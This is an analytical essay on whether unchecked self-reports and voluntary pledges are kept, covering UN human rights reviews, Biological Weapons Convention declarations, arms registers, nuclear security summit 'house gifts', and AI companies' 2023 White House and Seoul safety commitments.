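All 193 UN members took part in the first cycle of reviews. They received more than 21,000 recommendations and accepted 74 per cent of them, according to UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that promotes the review. UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) reports that the total across both cycles had reached about 57,000 by the end of the second. The average state therefore received almost 190 recommendations in the second cycle, up from about 110 in the first.

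An acceptance rate means little unless the reader knows what governments recommended. Edward McMahon, a political scientist, sorted the recommendations into five categories, mainly by their verbs.

| Category | What the recommendation asks for | Typical verbs |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Almost nothing, such as sharing information or seeking assistance | share, seek |
| **2** | More of what the state already does | continue, maintain |
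| **3** | Thinking about a change | consider, explore |
| **4** | General efforts | strengthen, promote |
| **5** | A specific step | ratify, abolish |

Denmark's "reconsider" belongs in category 3. Terman and Voeten reduced a similar five-point scale to three levels and used it to classify 41,066 recommendations from all the first-cycle reviews and 112 second-cycle reviews. States accepted 96 per cent of the recommendations praising them or asking for minimal change, 84 per cent of those asking for general efforts, and 56 per cent of those demanding a change in behaviour.

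Even 56 per cent may overstate what governments were willing to do, because they could choose which demanding recommendations to accept. They were 16 percentage points more likely to accept one about women, children or trafficking, and at least 12 points less likely to accept one about migration. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same point about treaties.

Cox (2019), in *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, found that states with worse records on civil and political rights receive more recommendations from reviewers.

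### What governments had done by mid-term

UPR Info asked governments, campaign groups, national human rights institutions and UN agencies whether 165 countries had acted on the 20,452 recommendations made to them. It asked two and a half years after each review, roughly halfway to the next one, and received comments on 11,527 recommendations. Based on those comments, governments had fully implemented 18 per cent of the 11,527, partly implemented 30 per cent and not implemented 48 per cent. The comments on the other 4 per cent did not give enough information to judge. Governments had acted on 55 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of those they had not.

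These figures depend on what people chose to report. Only 30 governments sent reports, while civil society made more than 800 submissions. UPR Info suspects that the true rate is higher, because campaigners tend to be critical and some governments wait until their next review approaches. But nobody commented on 8,925 of the recommendations, and if governments did nothing about any of those, they had acted on only 27 per cent of the total. The standard for "partially implemented" was also low, since any action towards the recommendation counted.

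UPR Info describes the recommendations as having "triggered" these actions, but its method shows only that somebody reported an action. Several of its own success stories have other likely explanations:

- **Sierra Leone** ratified two conventions on child labour in June 2011, a month after Slovenia recommended it. Ratification rarely moves that fast unless a government has already started.
- **Greece** received more than 20 recommendations on asylum in May 2011 and later opened a new asylum service. But its parliament had passed the law creating that service in January, the same month in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece over its treatment of an asylum seeker.
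- **China** turned down recommendations from Australia and Canada to reduce the number of capital crimes, then cut the list from 68 to 55 two years later. It had been restricting executions since at least 2007, when its supreme court took back the power to approve every death sentence.

The gap between 55 and 19 per cent has the same problem. Accepting a recommendation may commit a government to act, but governments also accept recommendations to do what they were already planning.

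### Criticism from friends

Tunisia's review in 2008 shows how gentle reviewing governments can be. Of the 64 states that spoke, more than 50 congratulated the government on its human rights performance. Japan, an aid donor, called Tunisia a model of democracy, and France avoided discussing torture and free expression. Less than three years later, mass protests drove Tunisia's president from power.

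Terman and Voeten tested whether this was typical. They measured how closely pairs of states were connected by their votes in the UN General Assembly, military alliances, arms sales and aid. States were generally more lenient with governments they had such ties to, but when they did make demands, those governments were more likely to accept them. A reviewed state was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation for each standard deviation by which the reviewer's voting record was closer to its own, or 8 points for the most demanding kind. States were also more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers than from other reviewers, by a similar margin. These comparisons account for each recommendation's subject and how much it demanded.

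Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a government can dismiss an enemy's criticism as hostility. A friend has good reason to stay quiet, so if it criticizes the government anyway, the government may worry about damaging a relationship it values.

Another possible explanation is that a friendly government can ask privately what the reviewed state would accept and then recommend that. Two recommendations to "adopt a law" would look equally demanding in the data even if the reviewed state had already drafted one of the laws. Terman and Voeten also acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the review changes how governments treat people.

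They found little support for another common worry, that governments go easy on others because their own review is coming. States reviewed in the same year spoke more often but were no more lenient.

Criticism from rivals is easy to ignore and may also do harm. Terman later wrote a book arguing that governments shame others most often where shaming is least likely to work, and that it can make abuses worse (summarised in UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires*).

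### Peers compared with experts

The UN's committees of independent experts are a natural comparison. According to UPR Info's *The UPR and Treaty Bodies*, ten committees monitor the main human rights treaties, each covering a subject such as torture or children's rights. They also question officials and make recommendations.

For *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, Carraro (2019) asked people involved in the UPR and the expert committees how well each encourages governments to comply. They rated the UPR highly for putting pressure on governments, but thought the committees were better at giving an accurate picture of a country's record and offering practical advice. These are perceptions, and people may overrate a system they work in, but the division is plausible. A minister can dismiss a committee of legal experts more easily than a request from a major trading partner, and a committee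 that specialises in torture knows which questions to ask about a country's prisons.

Terman and Voeten similarly observe that the UPR rarely uncovers new abuses. Reviewing governments mostly repeat what experts, journalists and campaigners have already found, some of which reaches them through the UN compilation and the summary of outside submissions. Without those sources, the reviewers would have little information besides the reviewed state's own account.

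### Ritualism and its critics

*Human Rights and the Universal Periodic Review*, a 2015 book edited by Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking, warns of "ritualism", which means following a procedure correctly while losing sight of its purpose or quietly resisting it. A ritualistic government sends a large delegation to Geneva, thanks its critics, accepts most of their recommendations and changes little at home. Its attendance and acceptance rates are high, so neither rate can rule out ritualism.

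Even UPR Info complains that governments too often rush to act just before their next review, "checking off" boxes without dealing with the causes of a problem. This is easy because mid-term reports are voluntary and nobody officially checks progress between reviews. The reviewing states could follow up at the next review, but many don't. When UPR Info examined how often second-cycle recommendations referred back to the first cycle, it found fewer links than it had hoped.

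Milewicz and Goodin are more optimistic about repeated review. In *Deliberative Capacity Building through International Organizations*, they argue that it can help a country develop the habit of discussing its record with other governments and its own citizens. On this view, a first review that changes no laws may still be useful if officials start meeting campaigners to prepare for the next one. The argument is hard to test because a government that treats the review as a ritual can hold the same meetings.

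Defenders of the UPR mainly emphasize its effects within the country under review. OpenGlobalRights' *A butterfly effect* describes how Kenya's government, civil society groups and national human rights institution drew up a plan with the UN human rights office for carrying out the recommendations. In Jordan, campaigners formed a coalition specifically for the review. For these groups, an accepted recommendation is a "hook" of the kind Keohane and Oppenheimer described.

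The results that the review's defenders cite vary in size. OpenGlobalRights' *Taking stock* credits the review with advancing reforms such as Côte d'Ivoire's law protecting human rights defenders, the end of bans on same-sex relations in Seychelles and Nauru, and Fiji's abolition of the death penalty. Fiji's change, in 2015, affected only military law. The country had abolished the penalty for ordinary crimes in 1979 and had not executed anyone since 1964.

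Even when a government accepts a recommendation only for show, campaigners in that country may still quote it in court or in parliament. But this requires a court, parliament or press that the government does not control, so the review probably has the least effect in countries with the worst abuses.

### The empty chair

For years, the best sign that governments took the review seriously was that they all attended, even North Korea. Israel stayed away in January 2013 in protest at what it regarded as bias, but it attended nine months later, after the Council rescheduled the session and Germany, a close ally, urged it to take part.

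The United States has been much harder to bring back. It had left the Human Rights Council once before, in 2018, but still took part in its own review in November 2020. In 2025 it refused to take part. It did not submit the national report due on 4 August, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *U.S. Failure to Participate in Scheduled Human Rights Review Betrays Nation's Values* (2025), and it did not attend its session on 7 November. UNN's *US ignored UN human rights meeting* quotes an American official who said the country would not let members "like Venezuela, China, or Sudan" lecture it. That objection would apply less to an independent expert committee, though the United States might have raised a different one.

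The Council responded the same day by urging the United States to cooperate and postponing the review by a year, to November 2026. It left open an earlier date, as CGLJ's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) notes. On 10 November 2026 the United States became the first country to miss a rescheduled review. It argued that taking part would imply support for the Council, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026).

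The Council then put the matter off until January 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reports that the Council postponed the review itself, while NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026) describes a delay in deciding how to respond. Some campaign groups want the Council to hear the evidence without the Americans. UN insiders told NPR that this could encourage other governments to stay away too, leaving campaigners to speak with no government there to answer them. But if the Council keeps offering new dates, other governments will learn that they can stay away without consequences.

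Nicaragua attended its review session and heard the recommendations, then stopped cooperating and missed the meeting at which the Council was due to adopt the report on Nicaragua. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups.

The review has continued despite two uncooperative states out of 193. Most governments have kept attending, just as most stayed in the Paris Agreement after the American withdrawals. But the two cases suggest that a state's attendance depends on the same relationships with other governments as its acceptance of recommendations. Israel had allies that wanted it to attend and whose goodwill it needed. Few governments have that kind of influence over the United States.

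### When peers make useful reviewers

Peers seem to be most useful when someone else has already established the facts and the party under review needs something from its critics. They can then turn a known failing into a diplomatic problem, which a committee of experts can't easily do. They are much less useful for discovering what a party hides, and the party's closest partners, whose criticism matters most to it, are also the most reluctant to criticize. Peer review would be harder still among AI companies, which are mostly rivals and can dismiss one another's criticism as motivated by competition.

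Whether peer pressure changes conduct is still an open question, but researchers could study it using the first cycle of reviews. The UN set the order partly by lot. It drew a starting country in each region and continued alphabetically, with exceptions for volunteers and for members of the Human Rights Council, who had to be reviewed during their terms. Researchers could exclude these exceptions and compare countries reviewed in 2008 with similar countries still waiting in 2010. They would need outcomes they could check without asking the government, such as treaties ratified, laws repealed or prisoners released. If review works, the countries reviewed in 2008 should have made such changes earlier. The comparison would miss part of the effect because some governments will have made changes before their own review, and it would also miss reforms that take longer than two years.

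A more precise test would use recommendations that governments prepared but never delivered. Only spoken comments enter the UPR's record, and in the early sessions some states ran out of time to speak. If researchers could collect those unused statements, they could match each recommendation with a delivered one that covered the same subject and required about as much, then compare how often the reviewed states carried out each kind. The comparison would be imperfect, because another state may have made the same point aloud. But if the reviewed states acted on undelivered recommendations just as often, the review probably caused little of the progress that its supporters attribute to it.

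## Can unchecked declarations be trusted? Biological weapons and arms reports

Governments under human rights review at least have to answer questions, and their reviewers can read what campaigners and UN bodies have found. Confidence-building measures (CBMs), the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, involve neither questioning nor outside evidence, so they show what self-reporting can achieve on its own. More than six times as many governments file them now as in the first year, but few officials regularly read them. The Soviet Union filed them on schedule while it ran the largest known biological weapons programme.

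### What the forms ask

The Convention allows research into defences against biological weapons, but to outsiders this research can look the same as work on the weapons themselves. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine needs much the same equipment as one that grows it for a bomb.

By 1986 there was already much suspicion. In April 1979 anthrax had killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military microbiology laboratory. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Convention had no inspectors to settle such disputes, so its members designed the yearly exchange "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

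The first exchange, in 1987, covered high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. Governments did not have to describe their military defence programmes or any past work on weapons. They added both subjects in 1991 and dropped the form on scientific contacts in 2011. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, the Convention's small secretariat, describes these changes in *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

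| Form | What the government declares | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **A, part 1** | Laboratories with very high safety standards | 1986 |
| **A, part 2** | Biological defence research programmes | 1991 |
| **B** | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 |
| **C** | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
| **E** | Relevant laws and regulations | 1991 |
| **F** | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
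| **G** | Vaccine factories | 1991 |

Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. A government with nothing to declare is supposed to file a form that says so.

### More reports, few readers

The table combines figures from Daniel Feakes's *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) with later counts from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Feakes heads the support unit, and CBW Events publishes independent daily accounts of the Convention's meetings.

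| Year | Reports filed | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| **1987** | 17 | 16% |
| **1996** | 52 | 38% |
| **2003** | 35 | 23% |
| **2016** | 83 | 48% |
| **2021** | 94 | 51% |
| **2023** | 106 | 57% |
| **2024** | 113 | 60% |
| **2025, to 12 September** | 108 | 57% |

The number of members that had never filed a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. But governments have not become more open with the public. They can make a report available only to other members, and most do. They published 35 to 40 per cent of reports between 2017 and 2021, and 35 per cent of those filed by August 2025.

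Governments can read all the reports, including the restricted ones, but few officials do so often. In late 2024 the support unit polled about 60 national officials who handle the Convention. Feakes gave the results in a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Of those who answered, 29 per cent never looked at other countries' reports, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and 7 per cent, or about four people, did so regularly. Intelligence analysts may read the reports more closely, but the poll would not have included them.

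The support unit has four staff and no mandate to analyse the reports. It has no budget to translate them either, although its website now offers machine translation. Feakes describes governments that send a general statement without any forms, others that send only what has changed, and summary sheets that don't match the attached forms. The unit can see these inconsistencies, but it cannot tell whether a government has left a laboratory off its list.

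For *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and other experts about the system. They conclude that it has not made a meaningful difference to confidence that members are complying, because participation is low, people doubt that the declarations are complete and accurate, access to them is restricted, and they are not analysed enough. Many interviewees did value collecting the information, because it taught their own government which laboratories it had and which ministry was responsible for them. The researchers had invited more than 160 people and offices, so those who agreed to talk probably care more about the system than most officials do.

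By the measures used to judge whether pledges have tightened, the declarations have mostly stagnated. Participation has risen a great deal, but the forms have hardly changed since 1991 and nobody checks the answers.

### The Soviet declarations

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. Around the time the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. There, and in separate military laboratories, tens of thousands of people worked on biological weapons, including plague, anthrax and smallpox.

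The Soviet Union, which was responsible for the worst known violation, took part in the yearly exchange when it began in 1987. Feakes lists Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's membership, among the nine countries that have filed every year since.

A reader in 1987 could have learned little from the declarations alone. The laboratory form covered names, locations and a general description of activities, so even a complete list would have shown where dangerous work was possible but not what it was for. The forms had no question about military programmes, so a state could conceal one without giving a false answer. The outbreak form was introduced eight years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, too late to cover it.

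A reader with other information could have judged the declarations somewhat better. Satellite photographs showed large plants, and some Soviet microbiologists published much less than their posts would suggest. An analyst could also have asked why a vaccine institute needed such thick walls. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons programme but badly underestimated its size. These signs were also consistent with a secretive state doing legal defensive research.

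The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw test chambers and production equipment that made little sense for civilian work. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) treat the case as a failure of the Convention, which relied on self-reporting and did not detect the programme.

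In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia used the new declaration form on past programmes to admit that offensive work had continued until March of that year. The form gave a government that had already decided to confess a way to do so, but the admission came after defections, visits by foreigners and a change of regime.

The confession did not restore trust either, even though Russia and the United States have both filed a report every year since 1987. The United States has complained for decades that Russia's later reports do not show what became of the weapons programme, and since 2021 it has stated that Russia still has one. Russia denies this and accuses the United States of running military biological laboratories abroad, including in Ukraine.

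### Inviting other governments in

Some members have tried to offer more than written declarations. France invited foreign experts to Paris in December 2013 to examine how it carries out the Convention, the first exercise of its kind. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another in 2015. These peer reviews dealt largely with laws, licensing and laboratory oversight. Officials can ask follow-up questions during such a visit, which they cannot do through a CBM form. But the host decides whom to invite and what to show them, and few other countries suspected the ones that volunteered of violating the Convention.

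Georgia's exercise was a harder test because Russia had specifically claimed that a public health laboratory near Tbilisi, built with American money, was a cover for weapons research. In November 2018 Georgia opened the laboratory to experts from 17 countries, who reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia declined its invitation and kept making the accusation. The visit may have reassured undecided governments, but it could not persuade a government that chose not to attend.

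According to CBW Events, some members see such exercises as a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to try out methods that a future inspection system could use. Both may be right, since a visit can teach inspectors something useful and also give governments an excuse to put off creating an inspection system.

### Arms sales and nuclear arsenals

One advantage of the UN Register of Conventional Arms over the CBMs is that governments' reports can be checked against each other. The General Assembly created the register in December 1991, after Iraq had used imported tanks and aircraft to invade Kuwait. Each year the UN asks governments to list their exports and imports of seven types of heavy weapon. Every sale has two parties, so if Germany reports selling 20 tanks and the buyer reports 12, a reader can see the discrepancy. The reason may be innocent, such as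 a delivery that straddled the new year. Comparing the two figures is still a weak form of verification, which the CBMs lack because a secret laboratory has no trading partner to report it.

Despite this advantage, participation fell from a peak of 126 states for 2001 to less than half of that by the late 2010s. This was partly because small countries with nothing to report stopped sending in forms that said so.

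The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, turned similar reporting into a legal duty. Almost three months after the 31 May 2026 deadline, 61 per cent of the 115 members required to file annual reports had done so, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026). About the same share of members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed CBMs in 2024, though they still disagree about whether they are obliged to. The comparison is rough because the two treaties have different members and different forms, but it gives no sign that a legal duty alone produces many more reports. Governments are more open about arms sales, though, and have withheld from the public only 23 of the 94 reports on how they implement the Arms Trade Treaty.

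Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers only have to report on their own progress towards disarmament, and nobody inspects that. In 2000, the treaty's members asked for regular reports. In 2014, all five filed reports under a common set of headings, but their contents were not comparable. For example, the United States gave the size of its stockpile and China did not.

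Governments can also become less open about their nuclear weapons. Britain used to publish how many warheads it had available for use. In 2021 it raised the ceiling on its total stockpile and announced that it would stop publishing the number available for use, arguing that ambiguity would complicate an enemy's planning. No rule required Britain to publish that number, so other governments could not object that it had broken one.

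### What inspectors add

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW routinely inspects what members declare, oversees the destruction of weapons, and investigates alleged violations, as Wasil and colleagues describe. A member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a site that another member has not declared.

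The system has worked best on weapons that governments admitted having. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. Without inspections, anyone reading the reports would have had to trust each government's claim that it had destroyed its weapons.

Undeclared weapons have been much harder to find. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors saw removed and destroyed. Inspectors then found gaps in the declaration, and Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons, including sarin in 2017. Other members eventually suspended Syria's voting rights. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody poisoned a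 former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

Challenge inspections were meant for such cases, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and the suspect would seem cleared.

Nuclear inspectors have had similar trouble. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a nuclear programme that Iran had not declared. As in the Soviet case, the first solid public information came from people with inside knowledge. The aftermath differed because an inspectorate already existed. It visited the sites, found Iran in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Britain and America, by contrast, had to negotiate their visits to the Soviet institutes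 privately, and other members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no part in them.

Inspectors make declared facts reliable and can follow up tips, but they have a poor record of discovering secret programmes unaided. Biological weapons would be harder to inspect than chemical ones, because a weapons maker can destroy a culture in an afternoon and grow another from a small sample. Companies also worry that inspections would expose their secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected an earlier proposal for biological verification partly because of this concern.

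### Where the talks stand

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including its provisions on transparency and verification. The members urged the group, which decides by consensus, to finish by the end of 2025, but its December session that year ended without a final report. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that governments could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure for the three-day annual meeting that followed, and they closed it on its first day. According to CBW Events, about a dozen delegations commented on the deadlock, and none explicitly supported Russia's position.

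The talks went better in August 2026. By the end of that session, governments had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, either formally or in informal meetings, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This included the whole section on CBMs, after a dispute over how to balance changes to the forms with voluntary measures. But none of the text binds anyone until governments accept all of it.

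The remaining disputes are long-standing. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected to the draft in recent sessions. Russia wanted the text to take up existing proposals for new forms, such as its own proposed form on military laboratories abroad. The United States questioned wording about "legally binding" verification.

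The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its results go to a review conference in 2027. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group agrees, inspectors would not come soon, because the draft only sets up another group to discuss verification.

### Why governments report, or stop

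Many governments that fail to file seem to lack staff and know-how more than willingness. In the support unit's poll, a third of officials said their country's report took them more than two weeks, and 42 per cent had done the job for only one or two years. Many have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. More countries filed when the unit offered training. It has run 55 training events since 2022, and nine countries filed for the first time in the first eight months of 2025, compared with one in all of 2020. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that most shortfalls come from unclear rules and limited capacity.

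Training doesn't fully explain the rise in reports. The number rose from 35 in 2003 to 58 in 2006, before the support unit existed, and grew only slowly in the unit's first eight years. The recent gains may not last, because voluntary donations pay for most of the training. Feakes warned that progress could reverse if the donations stopped.

A lack of feedback probably discourages some governments. An official who spends two weeks on a report that nobody mentions again has little reason to do it well the next year. In the same poll, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the reports together. Members could do this without inspectors or a new treaty, and it would provide the regular exchange that Hale considers essential to review.

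Simpler forms would help busy officials but might leave out the details that make a report useful. Japan has promoted a compromise in which newcomers file one or two forms in the first year and add the rest later. Compulsory publication would let academics and campaigners do the analysis that the support unit is not allowed to do, but some of the governments that now restrict their reports might stop filing.

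Rivalry seems to affect what governments report more than whether they report. The Soviet Union and the United States both filed CBM reports in the last years of the cold war, and Russia and the United States have continued to do so through the war in Ukraine. But China stopped reporting to the arms register in 1998 because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. China did not resume for nearly a decade.

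### What an unverified report can show

A report shows that some office in the government can name the government's laboratories, or at least those it chooses to list. It also puts a dated statement on record. If a defector or a satellite image later reveals a plant the government left out, other countries can ask about that omission, and officials find it harder to claim a misunderstanding.

An unchecked report is evidence that a government has no weapons only if violators are less willing than honest governments to file one. Suppose a treaty has 200 members, ten of which secretly make weapons, and half of each group files a report declaring no weapons. Five of the 100 reports then come from violators, so a country that files is exactly as likely to be cheating as one that does not. If reluctance to lie in writing deterred most violators, so that only two of the ten filed, the risk among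 countries that file would fall from 5 per cent to about 2. The Soviet record suggests that a determined violator is not deterred. If five violators filed, as in the first case, but inspectors caught four of them, one would remain among 96 countries, a risk of about 1 per cent.

Rising participation is therefore weak evidence of trust. Observing how readers use the reports would provide better evidence. The support unit could choose some countries at random, prepare translated summaries of their reports, and send these to officials in other governments. If those officials then asked more questions about the chosen countries, and the answers removed some of their doubts, reporting would be working as its designers intended in 1986.

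Even that would not be enough, because a false report can also remove doubts. Trust is useful only if it rises for honest governments and not for dishonest ones. Somebody has to check a sample of the reports against the laboratories to find out whether this happens.

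## Do promises made at summits get kept? Nuclear security and AI

Summits give officials and managers a deadline, because their leaders will want something to announce. At the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, governments delivered most of what they pledged, including the removal of several tonnes of material that terrorists could have used in a bomb. AI companies have also kept many of their summit promises, mainly promises of a specific document by a specific date. They and their governments have done worse on promises with no date or no agreed test of success.

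### House gifts

In April 2009 Barack Obama set a goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later, leaders and officials from 47 countries met in Washington to work on it. Most of the same countries met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

The joint statements needed everyone's consent and were mostly vague. Each government also brought its own, firmer pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift". At the next summit, governments reported on what they had done and usually pledged something more. Between summits, officials from each country met to prepare, so someone in each government had to keep track of what its leader had promised.

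In 2010, 30 countries made 67 national pledges. Shortly before the 2012 Seoul summit, researchers at two American organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, judged about 80 per cent of them complete. By 2016 the total had grown to about 260 pledges, and Obama told the last summit that governments had carried out three-quarters of them. Both figures depend heavily on governments' own reports, and both count a promise to hold a training course the same as a promise to give up enough uranium for a bomb.

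The removals of material are better evidence, because a country that has shipped its uranium abroad no longer has it, and the receiving country can confirm the delivery. Ukraine pledged in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. The last of about 234 kilograms left for Russia in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. In return, the United States helped pay for a new research facility in Kharkiv, at an institute that had held some of the uranium. Japan pledged in 2014 to send away more than 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from a research site, and had done so by the 2016 summit. Obama said governments had removed or secured a total of 3.8 tonnes of such material from more than 50 sites in 30 countries. Fourteen countries and Taiwan had got rid of all they had.

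Some of this would have happened without the summits. The United States had run a programme to collect such material since 2004, and Chile's last highly enriched uranium left the month before the first meeting. But countries fulfilled many of their promises just before a summit, which suggests that the meetings brought work forward. China, for example, promised a nuclear security training centre in 2010 and opened it about two weeks before the final summit.

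Politics could still stall a pledge. Belarus agreed in December 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, then suspended the plan the following August when the United States imposed new sanctions on it. The United States took until 2015 to keep its 2010 pledge to ratify a treaty amendment on protecting nuclear material, because Congress had to pass the necessary laws.

From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets". These let willing governments go further than the full group would. In one of them, Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States set out to make medical isotopes without highly enriched uranium by the end of 2015. The main Dutch producer finished converting in 2018, and the Belgian one finished later. The most ambitious joint pledge came in 2014, when 35 countries promised to meet the aims of international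 security guidelines and to host regular peer reviews. Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, did not sign, although China and India joined two years later.

### When the meetings stopped

Russia told the other governments in late 2014 that it would not attend the 2016 summit. It argued that the meetings let a small group of states direct the work of bodies with far more members, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It had also annexed Crimea that year, and its relations with the United States were at their worst since the cold war. Its absence was a serious loss because Russia has the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium. But the pledges had never covered most of that stock, because governments had largely confined them to civilian material. The 3.8 tonnes were only about 0.2 per cent of the world's total.

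The 2016 summit was the last. The leaders there adopted plans for five international organisations, including the UN, Interpol and the IAEA, to continue parts of the work. Around 40 countries set up a contact group of officials that still meets every year. The treaty amendment took effect five weeks after the summit, once enough countries had ratified it, and the IAEA continued to organise peer reviews for countries that asked for them.

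New commitments came more slowly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012, 24 in 2016, and 22 in both 2018 and 2023. In 2023 it also warned that security was getting worse in many of the countries it rated. The end of the summits is one possible reason for the slowdown, since leaders no longer had to show each other progress every two years. Another is that the countries most willing to give up their material had already done so, and those that remained had stronger reasons to keep it.

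### The 2023 promises to the White House

AI companies first made major commitments to a government in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight voluntary pledges at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models to look for dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. Nobody had to report on progress, and there was no follow-up meeting.

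In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how far the companies had kept their commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers scored all 16 companies on each indicator. A company got the point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

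| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| **83%** | OpenAI |
| **80%** | Anthropic |
| **77%** | Google |
| **73%** | Microsoft |
| **67%** | Amazon, Meta |
| **53%** | IBM |
| **50%** | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| **43%** | Cohere |
| **37%** | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| **13%** | Apple |

The average score was 53 per cent. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper gives 22.9 per cent in one place, but its scores for individual companies average 17.) Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let an American government institute test their models.

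The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Half the companies made no such models and received full points by default. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Most of these eight already belonged to an industry group with a technical standard for such labels. That probably made the promise easier to keep, since engineers had something definite to build.

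A company could keep its promises and still score low, because only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish evidence, and some companies had good reasons not to disclose their security practices. High scores may partly reflect what companies were already doing. The original seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories may have been companies whose existing practices fitted the commitments better. Testing whether the promises changed anything would require scoring the same companies as they were in June 2023.

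The two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their decisions, largely because the wording was too vague for them to tell what a commitment required. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that never caught up with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could have argued that most of the promises did not apply to it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

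Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as delivery and require a public report, for instance after six months. The house gifts of 2010 often met the first condition. For example, inspectors can check whether a country still has highly enriched uranium, if it lets them in. A company's commitment to "advancing privacy" has no clear point of completion.

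### A deadline at Paris

The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments kept one promise from that meeting by commissioning a scientific report on AI risks from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who delivered an interim version in time for the next summit and the full report in January 2025. Another promise, that leading companies would let governments test new models before release, took longer to carry out. Five months after Britain announced it, the news site Politico reported that most of the companies had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. By the end of 2024, British and American testers had examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

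The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a clearer deliverable. Signatories were to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one, and Naver published its framework within weeks of Seoul. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Cohere, Amazon and xAI did not publish theirs until February 2025, several of them in the last few days before the summit or on its opening day. That brought the total to ten of the sixteen original signatories. Magic and NVIDIA, which had joined later, also published frameworks.

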